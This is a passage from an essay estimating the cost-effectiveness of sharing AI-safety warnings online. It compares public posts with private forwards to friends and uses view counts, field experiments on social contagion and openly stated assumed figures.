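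Professional content gets far more views than an ordinary share. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that eleven creators in the Frame Fellowship made more than 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views in eight weeks. That is about 27,000 views per piece, equal to the exposures from about 500 ordinary shares.

The Future of Life Institute says posting one of its images takes thirty seconds. That time is worth 25 cents to someone who earns $30 an hour, which makes sharing about as cost-effective as buying adverts in the middle case. Giving the 25 cents to an average video project would buy 15 useful minutes, compared with one from sharing. But people can rarely sell a spare thirty seconds, and the next dollar a video project receives may achieve less than its average past dollar.

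The number of minds a share changes has to be estimated separately. The Observatory's founder reported that, on average, 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its articles or videos. If the same were true of the unconvinced people who open a shared post, an average of half a person per share, about one share in eight would change a mind. The earlier calculation for political reshares gave 0.00003 minds changed per exposure, or one for every 600 shares that reach this many people. The first estimate is probably too high, because survey participants pay closer attention than friends do. The second is probably too low, because people have firmer opinions about elections than about AI.

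### Forwarding to three people instead

Suppose someone sends an article privately to three friends. Each opens it with a chance of 10%, 40% or 80% in the low, middle and high cases. The sender tries to pick people who aren't convinced, and is right 70%, 80% or 100% of the time. All of these figures are assumptions. With the same reading times as before and no further forwarding, the results are:

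| Minutes from people not convinced | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | 0.02 | 1.1 | 160 |
| Three private forwards | 0.2 | 1.9 | 22 |

Forwarding does better than the post in the low and middle cases, and is less risky. The post does better only when it has a large audience that is unusually willing to click. With the other middle values unchanged, forwarding does better if more than about 23% of recipients open the article.

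It's unclear whether they would. In the League of Conservation Voters experiments, around 4% of people who got a private message signed the petition. More must have opened the message, but it came from an organisation rather than a friend. Coppock and colleagues also note that Twitter emailed people by default when they received a private message, so the email may explain some of the private message's advantage over the public tweet.

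Aral and Walker (2011), in *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, compared broadcasting with personal invitations more directly by randomly giving 9,687 new users of a Facebook app about films one of three versions. One version sent friends nothing, another automatically notified some friends of the user's activity in the app, and the third also let users invite friends personally. The notifications increased adoption by friends by 246%, and adding invitations increased it by a further 98%. Each invitation was more persuasive than each notification, but users sent far fewer invitations because sending them took effort.

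The same trade-off applies to AI warnings. If a post takes thirty seconds and three personal notes take three minutes in total, the post produces about 2.2 useful minutes per minute of the sharer's time, and the notes produce 0.6. Posting is therefore the better choice for someone short of time, while notes are better for someone who is short of goodwill or has few unconvinced followers.

### What the estimate leaves out

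Minutes of attention don't measure a share's effect on perceived norms. In the middle case, dozens of people see that a friend is worried about AI, though only one opens the article. If even a few of them become more willing to mention their own worry, this could matter more than the reading. Including norm effects would therefore probably raise the estimate, unless no one responded to the post. There is no good way to convert changes in a perceived norm into minutes of reading.

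The estimate also treats each share in isolation. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) reports a nationwide field experiment in which researchers encouraged one or two of a person's friends to share a mobile data coupon. Signals from two friends amplified each other, so adding up separate cascades would give the wrong answer. If the same holds for AI warnings, a share is worth more when its viewers have recently seen one from another friend.

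Rare large cascades would also raise the average, perhaps a great deal. The estimate assumes that everyone who reposts has an audience like the original sharer's, so it excludes reposts by celebrities. The odds of a large cascade are unknown for AI warnings, but if one share in 10,000 led to 500,000 extra exposures, the average would rise by 50 and nearly double.

The estimate would be lower if posting reduced the sharer's credibility. If each post made friends 5% less likely to open each of the sharer's next 12 warnings, the loss would equal 60% of an average post's value (12 × 0.05), leaving 40% of the benefit. At 10%, the loss would be 120%, and the post would do more harm than good. These percentages are invented, and a useful, accurate article could make friends more willing to open the next one. The risk is greatest for people who post often, because more of their later posts would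 be affected.
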